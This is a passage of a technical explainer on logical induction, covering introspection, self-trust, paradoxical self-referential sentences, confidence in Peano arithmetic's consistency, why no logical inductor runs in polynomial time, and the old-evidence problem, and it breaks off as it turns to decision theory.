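These sentences are quick to write because they contain the market's program, not its output. The sentence "P₁₀₀₀(φ) > 0.7" is short even if the price would take centuries to compute. It is also decidable, since anyone with enough time can run the market up to day 1,000 and turn the record of the run into a proof. The inductor has to price shares in the sentence long before such a proof settles their value.

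### Introspection

Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Let ψₙ be the sentence "today, on day n, the price of φₙ is between a and b". The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues states that the inductor learns to price ψₙ correctly on day n itself. Choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

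- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is at or below a − δₙ, or at or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ(ψₙ) < εₙ.

For example, let φₙ be the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7", and suppose its price on day n settles near 10%. Then the day-n price of the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between 5% and 15%" tends to 1. The endpoints a and b may change from day to day and may depend continuously on the prices.

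A trader can enforce this. Its orders are formulas in the day's prices, so it can buy ψₙ in proportion to how far the price of φₙ is inside the interval. Whenever the price is inside, a share of ψₙ is certain to pay a dollar once the deductive process proves ψₙ, so a trader that buys the share for 80 cents makes 20 cents. If this kept happening, the trader would exploit the market.

The theorem gives no guarantee when the price of φₙ is within δₙ of an endpoint, because a continuous trader cannot change its behaviour abruptly there. It also gives no guarantee for a particular φ on a particular day, because the inductor may not yet have learned how a sentence about a price relates to the price.

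### Sentences that contradict their own price

Gödel's diagonal lemma makes it possible to write sentences that refer to themselves. For any rational number p between 0 and 1, there is an efficiently computable sequence χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on for which the theory proves

χₙ ↔ (Pₙ(χₙ) < p).

Each χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. The case p = 0.5 is the example that rules out discontinuous traders. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every p, the price Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p.

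Suppose p is 0.8. A continuous trader can buy χₙ when its price is below 79 cents and sell it when its price is above 81 cents, with orders that shrink to zero as the price approaches 80 cents. The trader wins every one of these bets, so it would exploit the market if the price left the range from 79 to 81 cents infinitely often. The same argument works for any fixed distance from 80 cents, so the price must converge to 80 cents.

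Every χₙ is still either true or false, depending on whether its price on day n is below 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues' results on calibration, which compare prices with how often the sentences turn out to be true, imply that the share of true sentences among the first n comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. So, over some long stretches, the price must be below 0.8 on about four days in five, by amounts too small for an efficient trader to use. Once the deductive process has worked out the price on day n, later prices of χₙ move to 0 or 1.

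Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a high-precision brain scanner, who asks how likely it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim becomes false if you grow confident in it and true if you grow doubtful, so your probability is pushed towards 80%, until you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%.

Reflective oracles deal with the same difficulty by randomizing. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses them to study an idealized predictor that mixes many hypotheses and gives simple ones more weight. A program can ask such an oracle whether another program, even one that queries the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above some threshold. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks whether it will itself output 1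 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. Either definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers by a fair coin toss, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed. A logical inductor needs no randomness because it faces only continuous traders. It is also computable, whereas the oracles that Kusum cites are only computable in the limit, which means a program can produce better and better approximations but can't determine how close they are.

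### Expected values of uncertain numbers

Asking what an inductor expects its future prices to be requires expected values for numbers as well as probabilities for sentences. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that the theory proves to be true of exactly one number. Examples are "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, and 0 otherwise" and the price of φ on day n. Only variables with values between 0 and 1 matter here.

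The obvious way to define the expected value of X is to divide the range into intervals and average over them, weighting each interval by the probability that X is in it. On an early day this can go badly wrong, because the market may not have learned that X has only one value. With four intervals, it might price each of the top three at 90%. Weighting the lower ends of the intervals by these prices gives 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) = 1.35, although X cannot exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by asking only whether X exceeds each of n evenly spaced thresholds:

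Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

If the four sentences cost 90, 60, 40 and 10 cents on day 4, the expected value is 0.5. The expected value is always between 0 and 1. In market terms, Eₙ(X) is the cost of a bundle containing 1/n of a share in each sentence, and the bundle pays X dollars to within 1/n of a dollar.

As n grows, the expected values of a fixed X converge. The expected value of 1(φ), the variable that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, approaches the price of φ, and the expected value of "today's price of φₙ" approaches today's price of φₙ.

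### No predictable change of mind

In ordinary probability theory, a reasoner's current belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of Miss Scarlet's guilt should already be convinced today. Logical inductors have a similar property, even though their beliefs change through computation as well as observation.

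A deferral function f names the later day. It satisfies f(n) > n, and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). This permits delays such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ, and far longer ones. It also ensures that on day f(n), an efficient trader has time to recognize that the day it was waiting for has come. Write m for f(n), and write ≈ for a difference that tends to zero as n grows. Then, for any efficiently computable sequences of variables Xₙ and sentences φₙ,

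Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)") and Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)").

Garrabrant and colleagues call the first result "expected future expectations" and the second "no expected net update". In the digit example, if day m is late enough for the nth digit to be known, the price that day will be close to 1 for a 7 and close to 0 otherwise. The inductor cannot yet compute which, but the probability-weighted average of these possible prices is 10%, which is today's price.

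An arbitrage between the two days shows why. Suppose φₙ costs 30 cents today, while a bundle that pays φₙ's price on day m costs 40 cents. A trader buys φₙ and sells the bundle, which leaves it with 10 cents. On day m it sells φₙ and owes the sale price on the bundle, up to a small rounding error. If φₙ is then at 55 cents, for example, the trader receives 55 and owes about 55. It keeps about 10 cents whatever the price is on day m, so a trader could exploit a market that kept leaving such a gap.

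*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar law as a requirement for a hypothetical algorithm G, which estimates a mathematical quantity from a set of supplied arguments. For example, G might estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a proof that the first of these digits is 5, it becomes 90.5, and with all twenty digits known it is 78. The paper's law of iterated estimation requires that if G estimates the answer it would give with more arguments, the result must equal its current answer. This law compares sets of arguments and is meant to hold exactly, while a logical inductor's law compares days and holds only in the limit. The more important difference is that nobody has yet built a satisfactory G, and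 Christiano and colleagues worry that an algorithm could meet the requirement "by fiat", by treating questions about its own output as a special case. This would not help a logical inductor, because its predictions of future prices are checked against the actual prices. As an alternative, the paper studies whether G's errors average out to zero over a known distribution of problems, but it finds computational barriers to this too.

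### Self-trust

The self-trust theorem states, roughly, that on the supposition that the price of φₙ on day m will be above p, an inductor gives φₙ a probability of at least p. This rules out a kind of distrust that averages allow, where an inductor expects its future price to be right on average but thinks it will be mistaken whenever it comes to believe something strongly.

The exact statement replaces "the price will be above p" with a quantity that changes gradually. Let Ind(x > p) be 0 when x is at most p, rise in a straight line as x goes from p to p + δₙ, and stay at 1 from there on. The width δₙ can be any efficiently computable sequence of positive rationals. Then

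Eₙ("1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)") ≳ p · Eₙ("Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)"),

where ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side tends to zero. Dividing both sides by the expected value of the indicator gives the rough version.

Suppose p = 0.95 and the inductor expects the indicator to be 0.2, or roughly a one-in-five chance of becoming very confident in φₙ. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so the inductor must assign a probability of at least about 19% to φₙ being true *and* its later price being high. It can still regard φₙ as unlikely today. If the expected value of the indicator tends to zero, so does the right side, and the bound becomes trivial. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain what the inductor believes under suppositions it comes to regard as almost impossible.

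The proof extends the arbitrage by multiplying the bet by a weight w between 0 and 1, which depends on prices up to day m. On day n, a trader buys a claim that pays 1(φₙ) · w and sells a claim that pays Pₘ(φₙ) · w. On day m, it sells w shares of φₙ at the price Pₘ(φₙ). All the payments then cancel, so the two claims must have had nearly the same price on day n. With Ind as the weight, the left side of the self-trust inequality is therefore close to the expected value of Pₘ(φₙ) · Ind. Whenever Ind is above zero, Pₘ(φₙ) is above p, so this product is at least p · Ind, which gives the inequality.

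The weight w is also the number of shares in an order on day m, so it has to be a continuous function of the prices. A weight that jumped from 0 to 1 at the threshold would not give a legal order, and the theorem itself is false for such a weight.

### Why a sharp threshold fails

Let φₙ be the sentence "Pₘ(φₙ) < 0.5", which is true exactly when its own price on day m is below 0.5. The theory proves that φₙ is false if that price is 0.5 or more, so the inductor learns to give a probability near 0 to "φₙ, and Pₘ(φₙ) ≥ 0.5". Sharp self-trust would require that probability to be at least half the probability of "Pₘ(φₙ) ≥ 0.5". This last sentence is the negation of φₙ, and the inductor prices both φₙ and its negation near 0.5, for the same reason as with χₙ. The inductor therefore does not satisfy sharp self-trust, which would require a probability near 0 to be at least about 0.25.

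With the gradual indicator and a threshold of 0.5, the left side of the inequality is still 0, because the indicator is 0 whenever φₙ is true. The right side now tends to 0 as well, because traders hold the price on day m so close to one half that it exceeds one half by at most a tiny fraction of δₙ. If the threshold is 0.49 and the width 0.005, the indicator is 1 for every price near one half. The left side is then about 0.5 and the right side about 0.49, as the theorem requires.

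The exception makes sense, because an inductor that deferred to its future price here would assign φₙ a probability of at least 50% conditional on an assumption that refutes φₙ. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the inductor as trusting its future beliefs while still being able to do better than its future self on paradoxes. The result concerns the inductor's own later prices and does not settle whether an agent that reasons this way would approve of the successors it builds.

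### Trusting the axioms

An inductor over Peano arithmetic learns from that theory's theorems, so it is natural to ask whether it comes to regard the axioms as consistent. Let Con(k) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic has k or fewer symbols". For every computable function f, however fast it grows, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ("Con(f(n))") ≈ 1.

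This follows from the inductor's ability to learn patterns among theorems. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each Con(f(n)) is provable by checking every string of at most f(n) symbols and finding that none is a proof of a contradiction. There may be far too many strings for any physical computer to check, but the sentence Con(f(n)) is short, so an efficient program can generate the sequence. A logical inductor learns to give the nth sentence in such a sequence of theorems a high price by day n.

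The same reasoning applies to other consistent theories, including stronger ones. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, an inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to expect that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols. These results alone are unimpressive, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, because a program that presumes every theory consistent until someone finds a contradiction would do as well. A logical inductor also has to recognize inconsistent theories early. If an efficient program lists such theories, the day-n price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are enormously long.

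The general claim "Peano arithmetic is consistent" means that Con(k) holds for every k. A logical inductor's price for this claim converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, and the limit is not guaranteed to be high. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove the claim if it is consistent. It also cannot refute the claim, assuming that what it proves about ordinary numbers is true. A logical inductor's price tends to 1 only for provable sentences and to 0 only for refutable ones, so the price of this claim tends to neither.

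A logical inductor can be nearly certain of every Con(f(n)) and still keep doubting the general claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because Peano arithmetic has non-standard models. These contain all the ordinary numbers and also extra "numbers" larger than any of them. In some of these models, one of the extra numbers encodes a "proof" of a contradiction whose length is also non-standard. Con(k) is true there for every ordinary k, but "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is false. The deductive process never rules these models out, so they keep some weight in the inductor's limiting probabilities. The inductor therefore fails Gaifman's requirement in this case, since every instance of the general claim has limiting probability 1 but the claim itself does not.

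None of this conflicts with Gödel's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove, because a high price is not a proof. The inductor becomes nearly certain only of the separate statements Con(f(n)), each of which Peano arithmetic can prove anyway. The price of the full statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove, stays below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that this kind of trust concerns computations that search for contradictions, not the axioms in full generality.

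Someone who accepts that Peano arithmetic is consistent can condition the inductor's prices on that claim by dividing the price of "φ and the claim" by the price of the claim. The result is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's theorem also applies to this larger theory, so the new inductor's price for the larger theory's consistency again stays below 1.

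## Can a logical inductor be fast, or come with a known rate of learning?

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". These are separate faults, since runtime is how long a computer needs to produce the prices for day n, while a convergence bound is a limit on how many days pass before the prices are good. A market could produce each day's prices within a second and still take a trillion days to learn that 1+1=2, or it could learn this within seven market days that each take a computer a billion years.

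LIA's slowness and its lack of a known learning rate each come partly from LIA itself and partly from the logical induction criterion. Some of the slowness comes from wasteful choices in LIA's construction, but no logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can compute its prices in polynomial time. No computable rule gives the day by which a theorem's price will settle near 1, although one can calculate a limit on how much money a given trader will make from LIA's bad prices.

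### Where LIA spends its time

On day n, LIA runs the first n traders on its list, limits their losses, and searches for prices at which their combined orders gain almost nothing.

Running the traders already takes more than polynomial time. The list pairs every Turing machine with every polynomial, so for any power d it pairs a machine that never halts with a limit of nᵈ steps. Once that pair has entered, LIA runs the machine for nᵈ steps on each day n. Ordering the list so that high powers enter very late keeps the excess over polynomial time small, but every power has to enter eventually.

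Budgeter then scales each trade down until the trader's loss would stay within its budget in every plausible world. For m sentences there are up to 2ᵐ combinations of truth values, or more than a billion for 30 sentences. Budgeter also has to discard the combinations that conflict with what the deductive process has issued. Deciding whether any combination remains is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete and has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

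MarketMaker, as Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, also tests each candidate price list against every combination of truth values. This part is easy to speed up. MarketMaker ignores logical consistency, so the trader's best world can be put together one sentence at a time, by making true whatever the trader buys and false whatever it sells. Its largest possible gain is then a sum with one term per sentence:

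- if it buys s shares of φ at price p, the term is s·(1 − p);
- if it sells s shares of φ at price p, the term is s·p.

The number of candidate price lists is a worse problem. With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are 101¹⁰ lists, or about 10²⁰. Whole cents soon become too coarse, because on day 20 the trader may gain at most about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

A cleverer search would have to find approximate fixed points, which is hard in general. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for search problems in which a theorem like Brouwer's guarantees a solution but gives no fast way to find it. Approximating a Brouwer fixed point and finding a Nash equilibrium of a game are among the hardest problems in the class. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis later defined a related class, FIXP, for exact fixed points of functions built with addition, multiplication,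 division and maximum, which are nearly the same operations that expressible features use.

MarketMaker's task is no easier than the general problem of finding an approximate fixed point. Suppose F is a continuous map from price lists to price lists that the permitted operations can express, and a trader buys F(V)(φ) − V(φ) shares of each sentence φ at prices V, selling when this number is negative. If the trader buys s shares of φ, then s is at most 1 − V(φ), because F never gives a price above 1. The trader's gain on φ if φ is true is s·(1 − V(φ)), which is at least s². The same bound holds for sales if φ is false. If the trader's total gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world, no trade can exceed the square root of 2⁻ⁿ shares, so F changes no price by more than that. On day 20 this limit is about a tenth of a cent. MarketMaker has then found an approximate fixed point of F, so a polynomial-time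 MarketMaker that worked for every trader would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist.

### Every logical inductor is slower than its traders

These difficulties might be specific to LIA, since another design might avoid fixed points altogether. LIA itself may also avoid the worst case, because it needs prices for only one trader, its own TradingFirm, whose orders may be easier to price. A different argument covers every logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic.

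The argument uses χₙ, which is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Suppose a program could compute the day-n price of χₙ in time polynomial in n. Another program could then fill in two lists, one sentence a day, also in polynomial time:

| Price of χₙ on day n | Truth of χₙ | Entry on list A | Entry on list B |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 50 cents | true | χₙ | "1+1=3" |
| 50 cents or more | false | "1+1=2" | χₙ |

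Peano arithmetic can prove or refute each χₙ by tracing the run of the market's program through day n. List A therefore contains only theorems, and list B only sentences that the theory refutes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem that they call provability induction. If an efficient program lists theorems, one a day, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, and if it lists sentences that the theory refutes, the price tends to 0. The price of the nth entry on day n therefore tends to 1 for list A and to 0 for list B. So from some day on, the day's entry is priced above 1/2 on list A and below 1/2 on list B.

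But χₙ is the entry on list A whenever its price is below 50 cents, and the entry on list B whenever its price is 50 cents or more, so every day one of the lists has an entry on the wrong side of 50 cents. Therefore no program computes the prices of a logical inductor in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues give no lower bound of this kind in their discussion of running time, but the proof requires only their theorem and the diagonal lemma.

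Settling for approximate prices does not help, because no polynomial-time program can guarantee a fixed error smaller than 50 cents. Suppose a polynomial-time program Q estimates the day-n price of any sentence and, from some day on, is never off by more than 49 cents. Let χₙ now be a sentence that is true exactly when Q's estimate for χₙ is below 50 cents, and build the two lists from Q. The market's prices on list A tend to a dollar, so Q's estimates there must eventually exceed 50 cents. Similarly, its estimates on list B must eventually fall below 50 cents, which gives the same contradiction. A program can guarantee an error of at most 50 cents by always answering "50 cents".

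The argument excludes polynomial time but not, for example, n^(log n) steps, which grows only a little faster than any polynomial. LIA's brute-force search takes far longer than that. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices need to converge. They suggest that measuring this trade-off is a source of open problems.

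Elsewhere in learning theory, one can often make a slow method fast by delaying its expensive computations. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe this as Pitt's delaying trick. A learner that needs exponential time postpones each expensive computation until the computation is short relative to the amount of data that has arrived. It then runs in polynomial time and still does well in the long run, but it improves extremely slowly.

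A market can use the same trick. On day n it outputs the latest price list that LIA can finish within n steps. It runs in polynomial time, and its prices have the same limits as LIA's, so it is still coherent in the limit. But it cannot be a logical inductor, by the argument about χₙ. When a fast program lists theorems, one a day, this market learns each of them too late, because on day n it still uses prices from a much earlier day, when LIA had not yet reached the nth theorem on the list.

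### When will the price of a theorem be right?

A user of a logical inductor would like to know how long to wait for the price of a theorem to get close to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, if the inductor's theory can represent computable functions, no computable function gives, for every theorem φ and every error ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε.

The proof uses f to decide whether an arbitrary sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of φ. The other looks for a violation of the deadline, meaning whole numbers b and n such that n > f(φ, 1/b) and the price of φ on day n is at most 1 − 1/b.

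If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the search for a violation never ends because f is correct about theorems. If φ is not a theorem, it has no proof, and its price tends to a limit below 1. For a large enough b, the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, so the search for a violation succeeds. Exactly one search ends in each case, so if f were computable, running both would decide whether φ is a theorem. No program can decide this for a theory like Peano arithmetic, so f cannot be computable.

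The same result rules out a general computable deadline for learning patterns. For any theorem φ, the list φ, φ, φ, … is efficiently computable, so a computable deadline for every efficiently computable list of theorems would also give one for each single theorem.

The criterion itself sets no deadline, computable or not, because if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. The reason is simple for markets like LIA, whose prices for each day form a finite list. Changing the prices on finitely many days changes a trader's gains on those days by a fixed amount, which can't turn a bounded profit into an unbounded one. The change can also affect later orders that depend on those prices, but a trader can store the original lists and use them to place the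 same later orders as before.

One can therefore set every price in LIA to zero for the first trillion days and still have a logical inductor. This means that no theorem about logical inductors in general can imply anything about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day, so any such guarantee has to be proved for a specific algorithm.

### Limits on any computable inductive logic

Uncomputable limits also arise outside markets. Hilary Putnam held that a logic of inductive reasoning should have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and probabilities accessible enough for a "learning machine" to use. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study how far these conditions conflict when the language includes arithmetic.

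Mercier and colleagues mainly target the framework that Gaifman and Snir set out in 1982, which takes the ordinary whole numbers as given. It assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, whether or not anyone can prove it, and includes Gaifman's requirement about general laws. They prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, which is much stronger than proving that no program can compute them. If a formula did define them, "has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do.

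Gaifman and Snir knew of the difficulty and required definability only for simple observation sentences, which contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language that the work was meant to accommodate.

This theorem doesn't apply to a logical inductor, because a logical inductor doesn't meet the framework's conditions. It assigns the consistency of Peano arithmetic a limiting probability below 1, although that sentence is true if the theory is consistent. Its limiting probabilities are limits of a computable sequence, so a formula of arithmetic can define them.

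Mercier and colleagues also consider a weaker framework based on what a theory proves instead of what is true. Formulas can define its probabilities, but programs still cannot compute them. This result does apply to a logical inductor's limiting prices. Suppose a program could approximate the limiting price of any sentence to within 25 cents. Let δ be a sentence, similar to χₙ, that is true exactly when the program's answer for δ is below 50 cents. If the answer is below 50 cents, the theory proves δ, because it can prove what the program outputs, and the limiting price of δ is a dollar. If the answer is 50 cents or more, the theory refutes δ, and the limiting price is zero. In both cases the answer is off by at least 50 cents. The argument uses only coherence, so it applies to any assignment that gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. The proof that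 inductors need more than polynomial time uses the same argument with a limit on the program's running time.

A logical inductor's daily prices can be computable because they are allowed to be wrong about δ for a while. They approach the limiting prices, but no program can calculate how close they are on a given day. Whether this satisfies Putnam depends on how much he meant "accessible" to require. Mercier and colleagues treat a probability as computable only if a program can produce it to any requested accuracy, a standard that the daily prices meet but the limiting prices don't.

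### Counting losses instead of naming a day

The construction of LIA does provide a bound that holds on every day. MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1 in every world, and the combined losses of all the budgeted copies never exceed $2. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b), so its own net worth can never exceed

3·2^(k+b) dollars.

If the trader that buys "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents is first on the list and has the $50 budget it needs, the limit is 3·2⁵¹ dollars. LIA therefore cannot keep the price at 50 cents for more than about 13.5 quadrillion days.

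Most of this number comes from the weights, which Garrabrant and colleagues chose for convenience. The proof works with any positive weights that a program can add up exactly and that keep the combined losses finite. For example, one could replace the powers of two with

1 / (k(k+1) · b(b+1)(b+2)).

The combined losses are then at most 50 cents, and the limit for the same trader falls to $397,800. At 50 cents a day, reaching that limit would take about 2,200 years. That is still far too long to wait to learn that 1+1=2, but the change has no drawback and shows that the original figure had little to do with the problem itself.

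These limits are compatible with the uncomputable deadline because they restrict how often a price can be badly wrong, but not when. They also depend on the budget b, which has to cover the trader's losses until a proof appears, and nobody can calculate in advance when or whether that will happen.

Kusum proves a much tighter bound of this type for a predictor of binary sequences that has access to a reflective oracle. The bound concerns incomplete models, which describe some features of a sequence and leave the rest open. An example is the rule that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, which leaves the odd-numbered bits open. To compare the predictor with this rule, Kusum constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule on even-numbered bits and copies the predictor's probabilities on odd-numbered ones. The loss on each bit is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned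 to that bit. The predictor's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most ln 2 times the length in bits of the hypothesis's description, plus a constant.

Suppose the description and the constant come to 50 bits. The predictor loses at least ln 2 whenever it gives an even bit's correct value a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 50 times in the infinite sequence, however irregular the odd bits are. Kusum notes, citing Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this rule. A normalized version does learn it. Kusum's bound does not give a practical method, because no program can implement a reflective oracle exactly.

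Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), an earlier paper on the same kind of partial knowledge, proved that if the process generating the data satisfies any incomplete model on a countable list, the forecasts come to agree with that model. Like most guarantees for logical inductors, this one is about the limit.

The criterion also prevents a logical inductor from learning some patterns too quickly. Suppose a fast program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, but the proofs lag so far behind that the number of unproved sentences on the list keeps growing, and there are always plausible worlds in which all the unproved ones are false. A trader sells one share of φₙ on each day n. If the price is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, the trader loses at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total loss never exceeds a dollar. But on a day with 1,000 unproved sentences, the trader is at least $999 ahead in a plausible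 world where they are all false. The trader therefore exploits the market, even though every φₙ is a theorem and the prices approach 1.

To avoid this, the daily shortfalls 1 − Pₙ(φₙ) must add up to infinity. Shortfalls of 1/n do, but shortfalls of 1/n² add up to less than 2. A market that priced every theorem at exactly a dollar from the start would fail the criterion over a slow deductive process like this one, because the criterion measures profits in every world that is still plausible. The criterion is therefore not simply a measure of accuracy.

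### What a faster market would give up

A market can be faster if it has to resist a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time. Roughly speaking, it must still be slower than those traders, or they could compute the price of χₙ in advance.

Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest letting traders use only piecewise-linear functions of the prices, whose graphs consist of flat pieces. Exact clearing prices would then be rational, and MarketMaker would not need its tolerance of 2⁻ⁿ. But Budgeter would need a new design, because it computes its scaling factor by dividing by a quantity that depends on the prices.

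Restricting what traders may trade helps even more. If all of a day's orders concern a single sentence, MarketMaker can find a price by bisection, which doubles the accuracy at each step. The drawback is that such traders cannot buy one sentence and sell another on the same day, which is how a market comes to give φ and "not not φ" the same price.

One can also choose a simpler theory, in a language whose only sentences are comparisons of written-out sums, such as "12+7 > 15", and Boolean combinations of these. A program can check any such sentence quickly, so a market can price the true ones at a dollar and the false ones at zero. Suppose the deductive process issues, on day n, every true sentence of up to 2ⁿ characters. An efficient trader has no time to write longer sentences than these, except perhaps in the first few days. After that it trades only in settled sentences, at exactly what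 they are worth, so it gains nothing. This market is a polynomial-time logical inductor, but it has no logical uncertainty to manage.

A decidable theory can still lack a polynomial-time logical inductor. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, is decidable, so a program can determine whether any sentence in it is true. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every such program takes at least doubly exponential time on some sentences. Their proof uses short sentences that describe very long computations. The same technique can produce a version of χₙ that describes a polynomial-time market's own calculation, so Presburger arithmetic has no polynomial-time logical inductor either.

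Kosoy and Pathak study a learning problem, unrelated to logic, in which a learner can be fast and have a known rate of learning. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of many options, called arms, and sees an outcome that determines its reward. An unknown set of linear equations restricts the average outcome for each arm, and an adversary picks any outcome distribution that satisfies them. Regret is how far the learner's total reward falls short of the best total that someone who knew the equations could guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner whose regret grows roughly as √T, which is essentially the best any learner can do. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round is about 1% after 10,000 rounds and 0.1% after a million.

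The simplest version of their learner keeps an ellipsoid of outcomes that it treats as possible and chooses the arm whose worst case within the ellipsoid is best. It plays that arm for a block of rounds, averages the outcomes, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average falls outside. Few enlargements are necessary, because each one increases the volume by at least a constant factor. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so even here the tractable case is narrow. They require a definite rate, with regret growing no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1, because the delaying trick would make a weaker efficiency requirement almost meaningless.

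Garrabrant and colleagues leave practical efficiency as an empirical question. They suggest choosing a limited domain and a set of constant-time and linear-time traders, then using a standard method such as gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. They compare this with Solomonoff induction, which no program can carry out, but whose idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones resembles methods that work well in practice. Such a market would have none of the guarantees about polynomial-time patterns, so people would have to judge it by how well it predicts sentences whose answers they can check.

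Even an efficient inductor would spread its effort over whatever its traders traded in. LIA has no mechanism for concentrating on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, when someone needs an answer. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a separate program with limited resources could use a partly trained inductor to identify which other mathematical facts are likely to be relevant to the question, and sometimes train the inductor further.

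### Old evidence and new theories

An older puzzle in the philosophy of science also arises because thinking takes time. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference in 1915, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesian probability has trouble explaining how facts already known could support a new theory. An ideal Bayesian reasoner considers every hypothesis from the start and uses each observation as soon as it arrives. It would have used the facts about Mercury long before 1915, so they could not have raised the theory's probability again that year.

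Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1983 that a solution to logical omniscience might help with the problem of old evidence. Physicists already knew Mercury's orbit in 1915, when they learned that Einstein's equations imply it. This implication is a logical fact, and a reasoner with limited time can be uncertain about it. A logical inductor can assign a probability to such a fact and change other probabilities when the deductive process establishes it.

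Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution, in the sense that logical inductors get better over time at recognizing patterns in data they have already seen. LIA's construction suggests how this happens. A trader that enters on day 1,000 starts with the same small weight however well its strategy fits the first 999 days. But an established trader can run a program that tests many simple rules on the sentences settled so far and bets according to whichever fits best. When it finds a good rule, it can immediately use its existing wealth to bet on that rule's predictions, so the old evidence counts.

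Such a trader's time limit restricts how much old evidence it can use, because it must generate and test the rules within a polynomial number of steps. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as the main gap. A strong solution would explain how to invent a theory like Einstein's, whereas a logical inductor finds its "theories" by trying every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns.

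## Can an agent choose its actions with a logical inductor?

The obvious way for an agent to choose its actions with a logical inductor fails. The agent would have the inductor estimate the expected utility of each action, supposing the agent takes it, and then take the action with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why this doesn't work. An agent never observes what the actions it doesn't take would have led to, and nobody knows how to make an agent choose as if it had not yet learned the result of a calculation.

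### Expected utility given an action

Let A be the agent's action and U its utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The inductor's expected utility on day n, given action a, is

Eₙ(U | A = a) = Eₙ(U · 1(A = a)) / Pₙ(A = a),

where 1(A = a) is 1 if the agent takes action a and 0 otherwise. The top of the fraction is the price of a claim that pays U dollars if the agent takes a, and nothing if it doesn't. If that claim costs 30 cents and "the agent takes a" costs 40 cents, the expected utility given a is 0.75.

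A trader can bet on this number with a conditional contract. It buys the 30-cent claim and sells 0.75 shares of "the agent takes a" for a total of 30 cents, so the contract costs nothing. If the agent takes a, the trader receives U and owes 75 cents. If the agent does something else, both parts pay nothing.

### The five-and-ten problem

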